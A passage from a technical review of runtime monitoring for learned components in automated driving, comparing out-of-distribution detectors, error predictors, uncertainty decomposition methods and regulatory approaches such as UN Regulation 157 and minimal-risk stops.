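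Human judgement does not settle which images are OOD. One group of researchers had two people label images as OOD and kept those on which both agreed, but an image that is hard for people is not necessarily hard for a network. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is clear, but it applies to a whole set, whereas a car has to assess each sign individually.

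Proponents of this view present model scope as free of this ambiguity, which is true for classification, since a sign reads either 60 or 80. But much of driving is not classification, and there someone must decide how large an error counts as wrong. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied a network that maps nearby lanes. Raising the tolerated error from 0.3 m to 0.75 m cut the share of failing frames from 80% to 14%. Engineers must still choose the limit, but they can base it on what the car needs to drive safely.

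### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well unfamiliarity serves as a proxy for error. They paired each of three collections of familiar images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN, with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained classes the network had no output for, three contained images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 test cases.

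They knew which set every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it caught, and its precision, the share of the images it rejected that the network had got wrong.

On the novel classes, precision had to be 1, because a network with only cat and dog classes cannot classify a frog correctly. The median recall was below 0.93, so even this ideal detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. Both recall and precision were lower for altered images and attacks.

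The accuracies in the brightness example show how this happens. With equal numbers of original photographs and photographs at a brightness factor of 3, the perfect detector rejects all the bright ones and catches 88% of the errors, but 55% of the outputs it rejects are correct (author's arithmetic).

The recall figure also depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. If half the images are of novel classes and the network errs on 6.3% of the rest, the perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. If only one image in a hundred is novel, it catches about 14%, because most errors occur on familiar images (author's arithmetic). A car that stays within its operational design domain (ODD) presumably sees mostly familiar scenes, so recall on the road may be lower than the published figure. However, recall treats all errors alike, and a strange obstacle in the lane may matter more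 than dozens of slightly misplaced kerbs.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The one that caught the most errors checks whether a network's internal features fall within the ranges seen in training, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. Malinin and Gales had found something similar with their own measures. A developer who picks a monitor by its OOD ranking may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors. However, all these results come from small images, not traffic.

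### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) studied the same question in driving in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used DAVE-2 networks, which turn a front-camera image directly into a steering command, to keep a simulated car on the road at 30 mph. The networks had been trained only in sunny conditions.

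The test drives contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some occurred in extreme conditions such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group occurred in sunshine and resulted from faults that earlier researchers had deliberately introduced into the driving network. Grewal and colleagues wanted one predictor for all of them, whatever the cause.

Grewal and colleagues obtained uncertainty scores from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They fitted a statistical distribution to the scores from normal sunny driving and set an alarm threshold that normal driving should rarely exceed. They checked whether the alarm sounded one, two or three seconds before each failure. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the three warning times. Of the two earlier monitors, SelfOracle measures how badly a separate network reconstructs the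 camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the parts of the image that influence the steering.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 | 96 / 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 | 78 / 94 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 | 37 / 92 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 | 60 / 79 |
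| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 | 24 / 88 |

SelfOracle is close to a pure familiarity monitor, and its results fit Guérin and colleagues' argument well. It caught 95% of failures in extreme weather but only 57% of the failures that faulty networks caused in familiar, sunny conditions.

The ensembles did much better on the faulty networks, but the study did not test whether an ensemble can detect its own flaws. The ensembles scored images from existing recordings of drives in which a faulty network had steered. Their own members were sound, because Grewal and colleagues had kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake. The test therefore did not cover flaws that all the members share.

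In extreme weather, 58% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were false, although the abstract says ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms", even with few networks. The 50-network ensemble avoided this problem but took 17.7 milliseconds per image instead of 2.5.

The ensembles' threshold allowed one false alarm per 1,000 windows of normal driving, or about one every 17 minutes if each window lasts a second. Dropout's threshold allowed one per 100 windows, or one every 100 seconds on the same assumption. Precision would also be lower on real roads, because failures are far rarer there than in a test designed to include them.

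Warnings were less reliable the earlier they had to come. The 50-network ensemble caught every failure one second ahead, 99% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In milder weather it caught only 70% three seconds ahead. Earlier work in the same simulator suggested that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph, but that does not establish how long a person who has been reading would need.

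### Monitors for prediction and planning

A car with separate stages can also monitor its forecasts of where other road users will go. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined uncertainty about motion with uncertainty about the model and tested several scores on different prediction algorithms. They found uncertainty promising as a sign of failure but warned that it "should be used with caution". *Uncertainty as a criterion for SOTIF evaluation of deep learning models* proposes using epistemic uncertainty to find weaknesses in trajectory prediction, based on data from the CARLA simulator.

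Other researchers train a monitor directly on past errors. Advani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wiederer and colleagues attached two monitors to one prediction network. One measured how unusual the network's internal features were and was good at finding new scenarios. The other learned to predict the network's error and was better at predicting mistakes. Farid and colleagues, whom Advani and colleagues also cite, would go further and count only the errors that affect the car's own plan. A bad forecast for a cyclist already far behind the car, for example, can do little harm.

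Advani and colleagues made the comparison in their own lane-mapping test, using the LaneSegNet network. They counted a frame as a failure if its lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. Scoring how unusual the network's internal features were gave an AUROC of 0.729. Training a monitor to predict failures from the same features raised this to 0.773, and adding features from the camera images raised it to 0.780. A monitor that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825.

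Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with VAD, a network that plans the car's path. Its internal planning features predicted large path errors with an AUROC of 0.868. Prediction from the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features produced no clear improvement. This test is partly circular, because the definition of a path error uses the planned path. They therefore repeated it with other kinds of failure, including contact with the road boundary, and again found no clear gain from using the internal features.

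Despite these seemingly high scores, 33% of the remaining lane maps still failed the 0.5 m standard after the output-based monitor rejected the most suspicious 20%. When it rejected 40%, 23% of the rest failed. A car could not discard that many of its lane maps and keep driving normally.

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car and the road layout to predict imminent failures. The monitor, which was trained on recorded failures, outperformed the existing monitors it was compared with on the Bench2Drive benchmark. Advani and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether a monitor trained on the network's outputs alone would have done as well.

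Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a collision predictor for Baidu's Apollo driving system in CARLA. Its median warning time was 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, and it detected up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than earlier monitors at the same 5% false-positive rate. At ten frames a second, that rate gives a false alarm every two seconds on average (author's arithmetic), so a car would need to combine predictions from many frames before acting.

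### Setting a threshold without knowing what will fail

Engineers have to decide how high a monitor's score must be to trigger a response. Published results often make this look easier than it is. Grewal and colleagues took their thresholds from normal driving, but for each monitor they reported the confidence level that worked best on the failures in the test. Guérin and colleagues also used the best threshold for each test when they compared monitors. Engineers preparing a car for the road cannot choose a threshold this way, because the failures have not happened yet.

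In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues studied how much this matters. They tested 24 combinations of image dataset, network and monitor against nine threats, which were again novel classes, altered images and attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold on four sets of images: familiar images alone, and familiar images with examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

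They also had to decide what makes a threshold good. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 trials it led to a monitor that rejected everything. They tried balancing the numbers of right and wrong outputs before calculating F1, and they tried a different measure:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero. Using the balanced F1 caught more errors but caused more false alarms than using the g-mean.

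Thresholds worked best when the set used to choose them included examples of the threat the network would later face. When no such examples are available, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone and optimising the g-mean. Adding a mixture of other threats did not make up for the missing examples and often made the results worse. Some altered images barely affected the network's output, while some attacks that looked harmless made it fail completely, so the scores for right and wrong outputs spread out and overlapped.

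Even if a monitor predicts only whether an output is wrong, its designers set a better threshold if they know what is likely to make it wrong. This makes it harder to argue that causes can be ignored altogether.

### Three monitors in one framework

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitor familiarity as well as error. Guérin and two members of his original team are among the paper's authors. They use three monitors in sequence. An ODD monitor checks operating conditions, often with other sensors. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's internal features or its output for signs of error.

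One proposal does not let the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor use the network's internal features, on the grounds that if those features look strange, nobody can be sure whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misinterpreted it. This reasoning challenges methods that try to identify the source of uncertainty from the network itself.

They tested the monitors on aircraft landing, where a network had to find the runway in an image. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The OOD monitor checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edge detail. The model-scope monitor compared the network's final features with those from correct detections in training. The table shows the results per 1,000 ordinary test images, and the last column is the author's calculation from the others.

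| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught nearly half the errors. But the last column shows that the OOD monitor reduced the error rate only to 19.9%, compared with 20.2% if images were rejected at random. The model-scope monitor alone achieved most of the improvement that all three achieved together, while rejecting about a quarter as many images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones might do more.

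The term "out-of-model-scope" has acquired another meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to inputs for which a network's internal features lack the information it needs for the task. The paper's detector reached an AUROC of 0.96, but it was distinguishing images containing a runway from images with all four runway corners cropped out. Guérin and colleagues would call an input out-of-model-scope if the network put the runway in the wrong place, even if it had every feature it needed.

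### What an error score leaves out

Defenders of source-based responses can reply that an error predictor is also a learned model. It learns from the errors in its training data and may fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as the driving network does. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that learned monitors depend heavily on their initial data. To address this, they search the simulator for situations the monitor gets wrong and retrain it on those, but this helps only with situations the simulator can produce.

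The landing experiment offers the best evidence for this reply. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, the runway detector failed on 82% of them. The model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of those failures, while the simple OOD monitor caught them all. A monitor that does not rely on the network can keep working when the network's own features have become meaningless.

However, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image with mild noise, including the 68% that the detector had handled correctly. On images with moderate frosted blur, the two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

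Guérin and colleagues can accept much of this. They recommend including OOD images when testing how well monitors catch errors, which researchers rarely do. Familiarity can also be one of the signals that an error predictor uses. They object to treating familiarity as the goal. Still, no set of labelled errors can include errors nobody has thought of, so a low error score on a truly new scene deserves less trust than the same score on a familiar road.

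The other weakness is that an error score is not enough to decide what the car should do next. The calculation at the start of this section allowed only accepting or rejecting an output, but a car that rejects its reading of a speed-limit sign still has to choose a speed. The score also does not show whether another look at the sign could fix the problem.

Separate monitors can preserve some of this information, because each alarm can be traced to the monitor that raised it. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, however, the system rejected the image whichever of the three monitors raised the alarm. Developers have a similar problem after the drive, because a high error score can help them find the relevant recording but does not identify what needs repair.

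## The view that operating limits and a guaranteed stop should decide

A monitor that estimates the source of uncertainty or the chance of error usually relies on one learned component to assess how far to trust another. Many safety engineers would rather start with facts that the car can establish without the model. They write down the conditions in which the system may drive, check them with separate signals, and keep a stop available whatever the model's output.

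When every network in an ensemble misreads a temporary 60 sign as 80, a map can still show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, a rain sensor can measure a downpour, and a self-test can detect a failed radar. These checks don't correct the misread sign, but they work regardless of the networks' errors.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* explains that a safety case, the manufacturer's argument that its car is safe, covers only the operational design domain (ODD). The argument therefore fails unless the car has a way to stay inside the ODD, such as the stopped state. The paper also calls for a hierarchy of stopped states, because a damaged system may be unable to reach the best one. A car that can no longer steer, for instance, has to stop where it is instead of parking on the shoulder.

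### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed rules of this kind. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. They may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so it can leave a fast lane before it stops.

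A driver can activate the system only if:

- the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over;
- no failure affects the system, its self-check is positive and its data recorder works;
- the road is of the permitted type, and the weather and infrastructure allow operation.

If one of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a transition demand (a takeover request) at once. The timing of the demand and of any stop depends on what has happened.

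| Trigger | Examples | Transition demand | Earliest minimal-risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event | 10 s after the demand |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry | On detection | 10 s after the demand |
| Failure | Loss of one sensor | On detection | 10 s after the demand |
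| Severe failure | Failed control unit, brake failure, sudden loss of tyre pressure | On detection | Immediately |

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, such as when something blocks the lane. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. Measured response times can show whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver who has been reading.

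If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a stop, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or throughout if the failure is severe. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at the full 4.0 m/s² travels 361 m before braking and another 163 m while braking. The demand therefore has to come at least 524 m before a motorway exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 m (author's arithmetic).

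The car can still brake for an obstacle. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires a separate emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, and the system continues to operate afterwards. This is the response needed when a worker steps into the lane, since neither a takeover request nor a ten-second wait would help.

The rules rely heavily on spare equipment to handle failures. The loss of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also threatens safe operation, so the car must be able to drive for at least ten seconds on its remaining sensors. In a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately, but it must still try to make a safe handover possible. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop.

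One provision of the regulation replaces an estimate of what the car cannot see with a worst-case assumption. If the sensors detect nothing approaching from behind before a lane change, the car must assume that a vehicle is just beyond sensor range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For a stop on the hard shoulder, it must assume a slower vehicle. This rule needs no probability estimate and works equally well whether distance or darkness limits the sensors, provided that the car uses their actual range.

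The rules on handing over and stopping match responses to types of event, such as an exit, a storm or a failed control unit. They do not require anyone to estimate the model's uncertainty or diagnose its source, and an engineer can define most of these events without referring to training data.

However, under the United Nations text, every response to an unplanned event begins "upon detection", so a network that fails to notice roadworks will not trigger a demand that the driver take over. The text also requires the system to recognise all situations in which it must hand back control. Manufacturers must work out how to do this and declare the types of situation in their application for approval.

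### Vehicles with nobody to take over

European Union law applies the same approach to cars that have no driver to warn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force and was last consolidated in March 2026, covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Some of these vehicles also have a driver's seat for manual driving, but they may switch modes only at a standstill.

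Such a vehicle therefore cannot issue a takeover request while moving. An operator on board or at a remote site may request a minimal-risk manoeuvre but may not drive the vehicle. Uncertainty estimates can only help the vehicle choose whether to continue, continue more cautiously, request limited assistance or stop.

In the regulation, a control strategy is the planned response to a set of conditions, such as a lower maximum speed, a minimal-risk manoeuvre or remote intervention. Manufacturers must explain how the system stays safe when a component is faulty, when outside conditions disturb it, and when conditions would exceed the ODD.

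That division does not correspond to the one between model and distributional uncertainty. The regulation's "operational safety" covers missed detections, fog and foreseeable mistakes by other road users, all of which can cause harm even when no part is faulty. A missed detection might result from an unfamiliar object, a poorly determined model or a model flaw. In each case, the manufacturer must show that the risk is acceptable.

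### The rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one feature on one kind of road, but the rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 cover automated driving in general. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that provides for countries to recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

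Neither text has the legal force that the word "adopted" suggests. UN News (2026) reported that Regulation 185 would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a legal notice issued on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It will enter into force on the day of adoption, which can be no earlier than the end of January 2027. The global text has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country is expected to begin a national process to incorporate some or all of it, but may report that it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

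The new rules rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling hazards), its safety case, and monitoring of cars in service. Overall, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

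In April, SAE International proposed clarifying in the accompanying guidance that every feature must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after an ODD exit (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). This would apply whether or not the feature relies on a fallback user, the person expected to take over. The guidance is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027.

Under a June amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers are to describe how a feature responds to failures, such as through fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems, or the removal of some automated functions. The GlobalAutoRegs summary shows that a May proposal put the deceleration for a fallback to a mitigated risk condition at 4 m/s², which matches the limit in Regulation 157.

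The provisions on user readiness are less settled. Before it gives up control, the car must confirm that the person is "suitably engaged", using signs such as where they are looking. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes for a meeting in October, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They objected that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They also wanted warnings to grow stronger if the person is slow to respond, and any entertainment the car had allowed to stop automatically.

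Another of their proposals addresses the choice between handing over and stopping. If there is too little time for a safe transition, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition rather than hand control to an unprepared person. Under that rule, the decision depends on the time left, whatever caused the problem. The car would need an estimate of how soon it might fail, which a label such as "distributional" does not provide.

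NHTSA's outline of the draft lists six subjects: the driving task, interactions with users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. It mentions neither a model's uncertainty nor the source of that uncertainty. The outline is short, so the draft could still contain a clause on the subject, but other documents also suggest that rules specific to learned models are still to come. In October, Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, and only then consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

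### Turning written limits into checks

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the written limits while the car is moving, so those limits have to be precise. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* provides a hierarchical list of operating conditions and a format for using them to define an ODD, mainly for Level 3 and Level 4.

Engineers might turn a hypothetical limit of "no heavy rain" into a maximum of 8 mm an hour on the rain sensor, and then decide how long the reading must stay above that before the car responds. A car that responded to a single reading could request a takeover because of spray from a lorry, while one that waited a minute could drive 2.2 km through a storm at 130 km/h (author's arithmetic).

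Most of Regulation 157's conditions can be handled this way. A map and a satellite position show the type of road and the distance to the exit. Wheel sensors measure speed, self-tests find electrical faults, and a seat sensor and a cabin camera show whether the driver is available. Visibility is harder, because a car often judges it from the same cameras that supply the learned model. The regulation's own check has a similar limitation. After each start, the system must have detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range, which tests the sensors and the recognition software together.

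A monitor can also trigger a milder response than a handover. Under Regulation 157, the maximum speed at any moment depends on the weather and the sensors' capabilities, so a car in light fog should slow down before handing control back to the driver.

Moving from one set of conditions to another creates its own risk. A car on a dry road may be following at a safe distance when it reaches a wet stretch. If its maximum braking falls from 8 to 5 m/s², its braking distance from 100 km/h grows from 48 m to 77 m (author's arithmetic). Both stretches may be within the ODD, but for a few seconds the gap is too short. Fraunhofer IKS's *safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* proposes two thresholds for such moments: the minimum braking capacity that would still avoid hitting the vehicle in front if that vehicle braked hard, and the time the car needs to become safe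 again. These thresholds determine whether the car can continue or must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

CEDR, the association of European road authorities, notes that an automated driving system usually has more possible responses the earlier it receives information about a problem. For example, advance notice of roadworks could let a car change its route, while a car that first detects them with its camera may only be able to brake. Operating limits are of little help to road authorities if only the manufacturer knows them. CEDR observes that the authorities do not fully know what these systems can do, and regularly overestimate or underestimate them.

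### Inside the limits and still wrong

The obvious objection is that nobody can list every unfamiliar scene. Regulation 157 defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". A fallen load fits that definition, but a more unusual obstacle may not be on any manufacturer's list. Written limits also don't catch flaws in the model. A car can misread the 60 sign on a permitted motorway, in dry weather, even when all its sensors pass their tests.

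Dario and colleagues' aircraft-landing experiment suggests this is a serious gap. Their ODD monitor barely lowered the error rate among the images it accepted. The monitor was simple and the task was not driving, but a car's written limits could have the same weakness.

The first reply is redundancy, in which engineers give the car a second way to reach the answer rather than relying on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose two channels each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. If a tenth of the first channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, both miss it about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often (author's arithmetic). The second channel is therefore most useful when it uses a different sensor and a different method, and a second network trained on the same mislabelled images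 as the first adds very little.

Diverse information sources protect against some errors better than others. Radar can detect a parked van even if the camera's network was not trained on one like it, and the car can brake without knowing what the object is. But radar cannot read a temporary speed limit sign, and an ordinary map holds only the permanent limit, perhaps 120 km/h. If the camera misreads a 60 km/h sign as 80, a car that cautiously takes the lower of the camera and map values still drives at 80.

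Supporters rely on the safety case to address flaws like this one. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider ordinary traffic, failures and critical scenarios, including unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. In conditions it does not specify, Regulation 157 requires the car to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. These duties make the manufacturer responsible, but they do not provide a way to find a flaw that its tests have missed.

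Monitoring cars in service may find the flaw later. Gansch and Adee preferred this approach for problems that a model cannot represent, and it can work with simple measurements. The European Commission told the October meeting about a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Neither measure needs access to a learned model. But monitoring can only detect the flaw after it has caused some dangerous driving, so it protects later cars but not the first one. The repair also takes time because a retrained model is a new software version that needs fresh validation, according to a paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

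This view depends on stops being safe, but the reporting rules do not cover some unsafe ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted in April that the new text does not require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, a term it leaves undefined, or when conflicts occur on the way there. In July, the drafters removed wording on the choice of stopping place from the guidance and postponed the question. A stop can do harm, and regulators will find it hard to judge how safe the fallback is if bad stops go unreported.

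The stop also depends partly on the model. Braking in a straight line requires little perception, but to reach the shoulder the vehicle must find it, check for traffic and steer around obstacles. If it uses its usual perception system to do this, the flaw that made the stop necessary can also make the stop fail. A guaranteed stop therefore requires either a second channel that can complete the manoeuvre alone or a simpler stop in the lane, which has its own dangers.

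Strict limits also make a system less useful. S&P Global listed regular switch-offs among the reasons for BMW's retreat from Level 3. With so few Level 3 cars on sale, there is little road experience to show how well this approach works. China is nevertheless writing it into law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the country's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, or at least in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

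These rules leave room for uncertainty estimates. A manufacturer that must recognise every situation requiring a handover could use a measure of unfamiliarity as one of its detectors, alongside the map and the rain sensor, with the stop still available if the measure fails. To justify a separate response to that measure, the manufacturer would have to show that it detects unfamiliar scenes specifically, rather than rising whenever the model is unsure.

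## Can distributional and model uncertainty be measured separately?

A planner that responds differently to an unfamiliar sign and one the model has learned badly has to distinguish distributional from model uncertainty. Most published tests instead check whether a method can distinguish data uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which usually includes both distributional and model uncertainty.

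Researchers also create "epistemic" uncertainty in two ways. Some shrink the training set, which increases model uncertainty because more parameter settings remain plausible. Others show a trained network images unlike its training images, which creates distributional uncertainty. Both groups call the result "epistemic", so readers can easily mistake success in one kind of test for success in the other.

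### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, dropout and two evidential networks, produce a spread of class probabilities for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into a data part and an epistemic part.

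The two parts ranked the images in nearly the same order. If they measured different things, many images would score high on one and low on the other. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The Bregman decomposition, another way of splitting the uncertainty, separated them no better.

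Some correlation is unavoidable. ImageNet contains relatively few examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous, so a network should be unsure about both the class and its own parameters on such images. To estimate this overlap, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the networks' epistemic estimates and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This is well below 0.78, but noise in either quantity would lower the correlation, so the real overlap could be larger.

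Measuring the uncertainties separately worked better with two scores from different methods. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, and the other came from an ordinary classifier. Their correlation was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also the best at detecting unfamiliar images and did not correlate with annotators' disagreement, as a pure measure of distributional uncertainty should not.

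However, the "unfamiliar" images were ImageNet photographs that researchers had corrupted at the second of five severity levels. Only the Mahalanobis detector had trained on corruptions of that severity, and it lost its advantage at level three. The result shows that two scores can carry different information, but developers cannot train a detector on every problem the car will meet. Researchers also disagree about whether a blurred picture of a familiar object counts as an unfamiliar input.

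The estimates of data uncertainty were mediocre. For almost all methods, their correlation with annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible correlation is unknown, but it is below 1 because many images tie. A car that looked again whenever such an estimate was high would often do so for the wrong images.

The comparison also gives reason for caution about small-image experiments, which supply much of the evidence for both Prior Networks and error monitors. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

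### When correlation is not a failure

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test of whether estimates measure data and model uncertainty separately. Suppose a developer has few images of country roads at night, and those images are dark and hard to read. Both uncertainties would be high for such roads, so even accurate estimates of them would be correlated.

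One proposed test changes one source of uncertainty at a time and checks two properties. An estimate is consistent if it rises with its own source, and orthogonal if a change in the other source does not affect it. Consistency alone is not enough, because total uncertainty rises with both sources and would therefore count as a consistent estimate of either.

One experiment varied the share of the available data used to train the networks from 1% to 100%, which should change only model uncertainty. Another randomly swapped up to 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly data uncertainty. The experiments used two sets of small images, chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain activity.

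With the entropy formula, the epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew and responded only slightly to the swapped labels. The data estimate rose with the size of the training set, with a correlation of about 0.6, even though the noise in the data had not changed. An alternative formula that treats the network's raw class scores as normally distributed did worse, because its epistemic estimate closely followed the proportion of swapped labels.

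De Jong and colleagues then trained an ensemble from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate passed both checks, but its data estimate again failed on orthogonality. This is good evidence that an ensemble can detect a shortage of training examples for large photographs. It is weaker evidence about a muddy speed-limit sign, because swapping labels does not make the images any less clear.

The two parts of the entropy formula add up to a total that cannot exceed a fixed maximum. If the data part reaches that maximum, the epistemic part must be zero. A sign that is both illegible and of an unknown type therefore cannot score high on both parts.

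The two groups' results may differ partly because Mucsányi and colleagues began with pretrained networks. De Jong and colleagues found that adapted pretrained networks behave differently from networks trained from scratch. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found that label noise affected the epistemic estimate more when they adapted a pretrained network. They conclude that how a method approximates the range of plausible parameters matters at least as much as the formula applied afterwards. Results from networks trained from scratch may therefore not apply to a carmaker's camera network if it was adapted from a pretrained one.

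### Separate scores for separate jobs

Some researchers have followed the suggestion to take each estimate from a different part of the system. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text. Several small prediction modules share one language model, and their disagreement gives the epistemic estimate. Another module learns to predict how much human annotators will disagree, which gives the data estimate.

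On restaurant reviews, the data estimate correlated at 0.742 with how often annotators had marked an answer as unknown, compared with 0.345 for an ordinary ensemble. Much of this gain presumably comes from training on the annotators' answers, which an ordinary ensemble does not use. The epistemic estimate improved less, correlating at 0.251 with errors, compared with 0.201 for the ensemble, and the system classified fewer reviews correctly than the ensemble did (68.2% compared with 71.1%). A developer using this approach for driving would need several people to label the same scenes. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two estimates cannot become one because they come from different parameters, but the modules share the same language model, so the estimates could still be correlated.

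Even one kind of uncertainty may have no single best measure. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that the best measure depends on the task. Mutual information worked best for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For deciding which predictions to reject, they recommend total uncertainty, calculated with the task's own penalty for errors.

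They also tested a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. Suppose one network gives a 55% probability to a speed limit of 60 and another gives it 95%, with the remaining probability on 80. The measure is zero because both networks rank 60 as most likely. The mutual information is 0.119 nats because their probabilities differ (author's arithmetic). A planner that uses only the speed limit could ignore this difference, but it might be needed to detect unfamiliar signs.

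Mutual information is not always the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the best scores for this were often not based on disagreement. A developer has to test candidate scores on the intended task, as supporters of error prediction also recommend.

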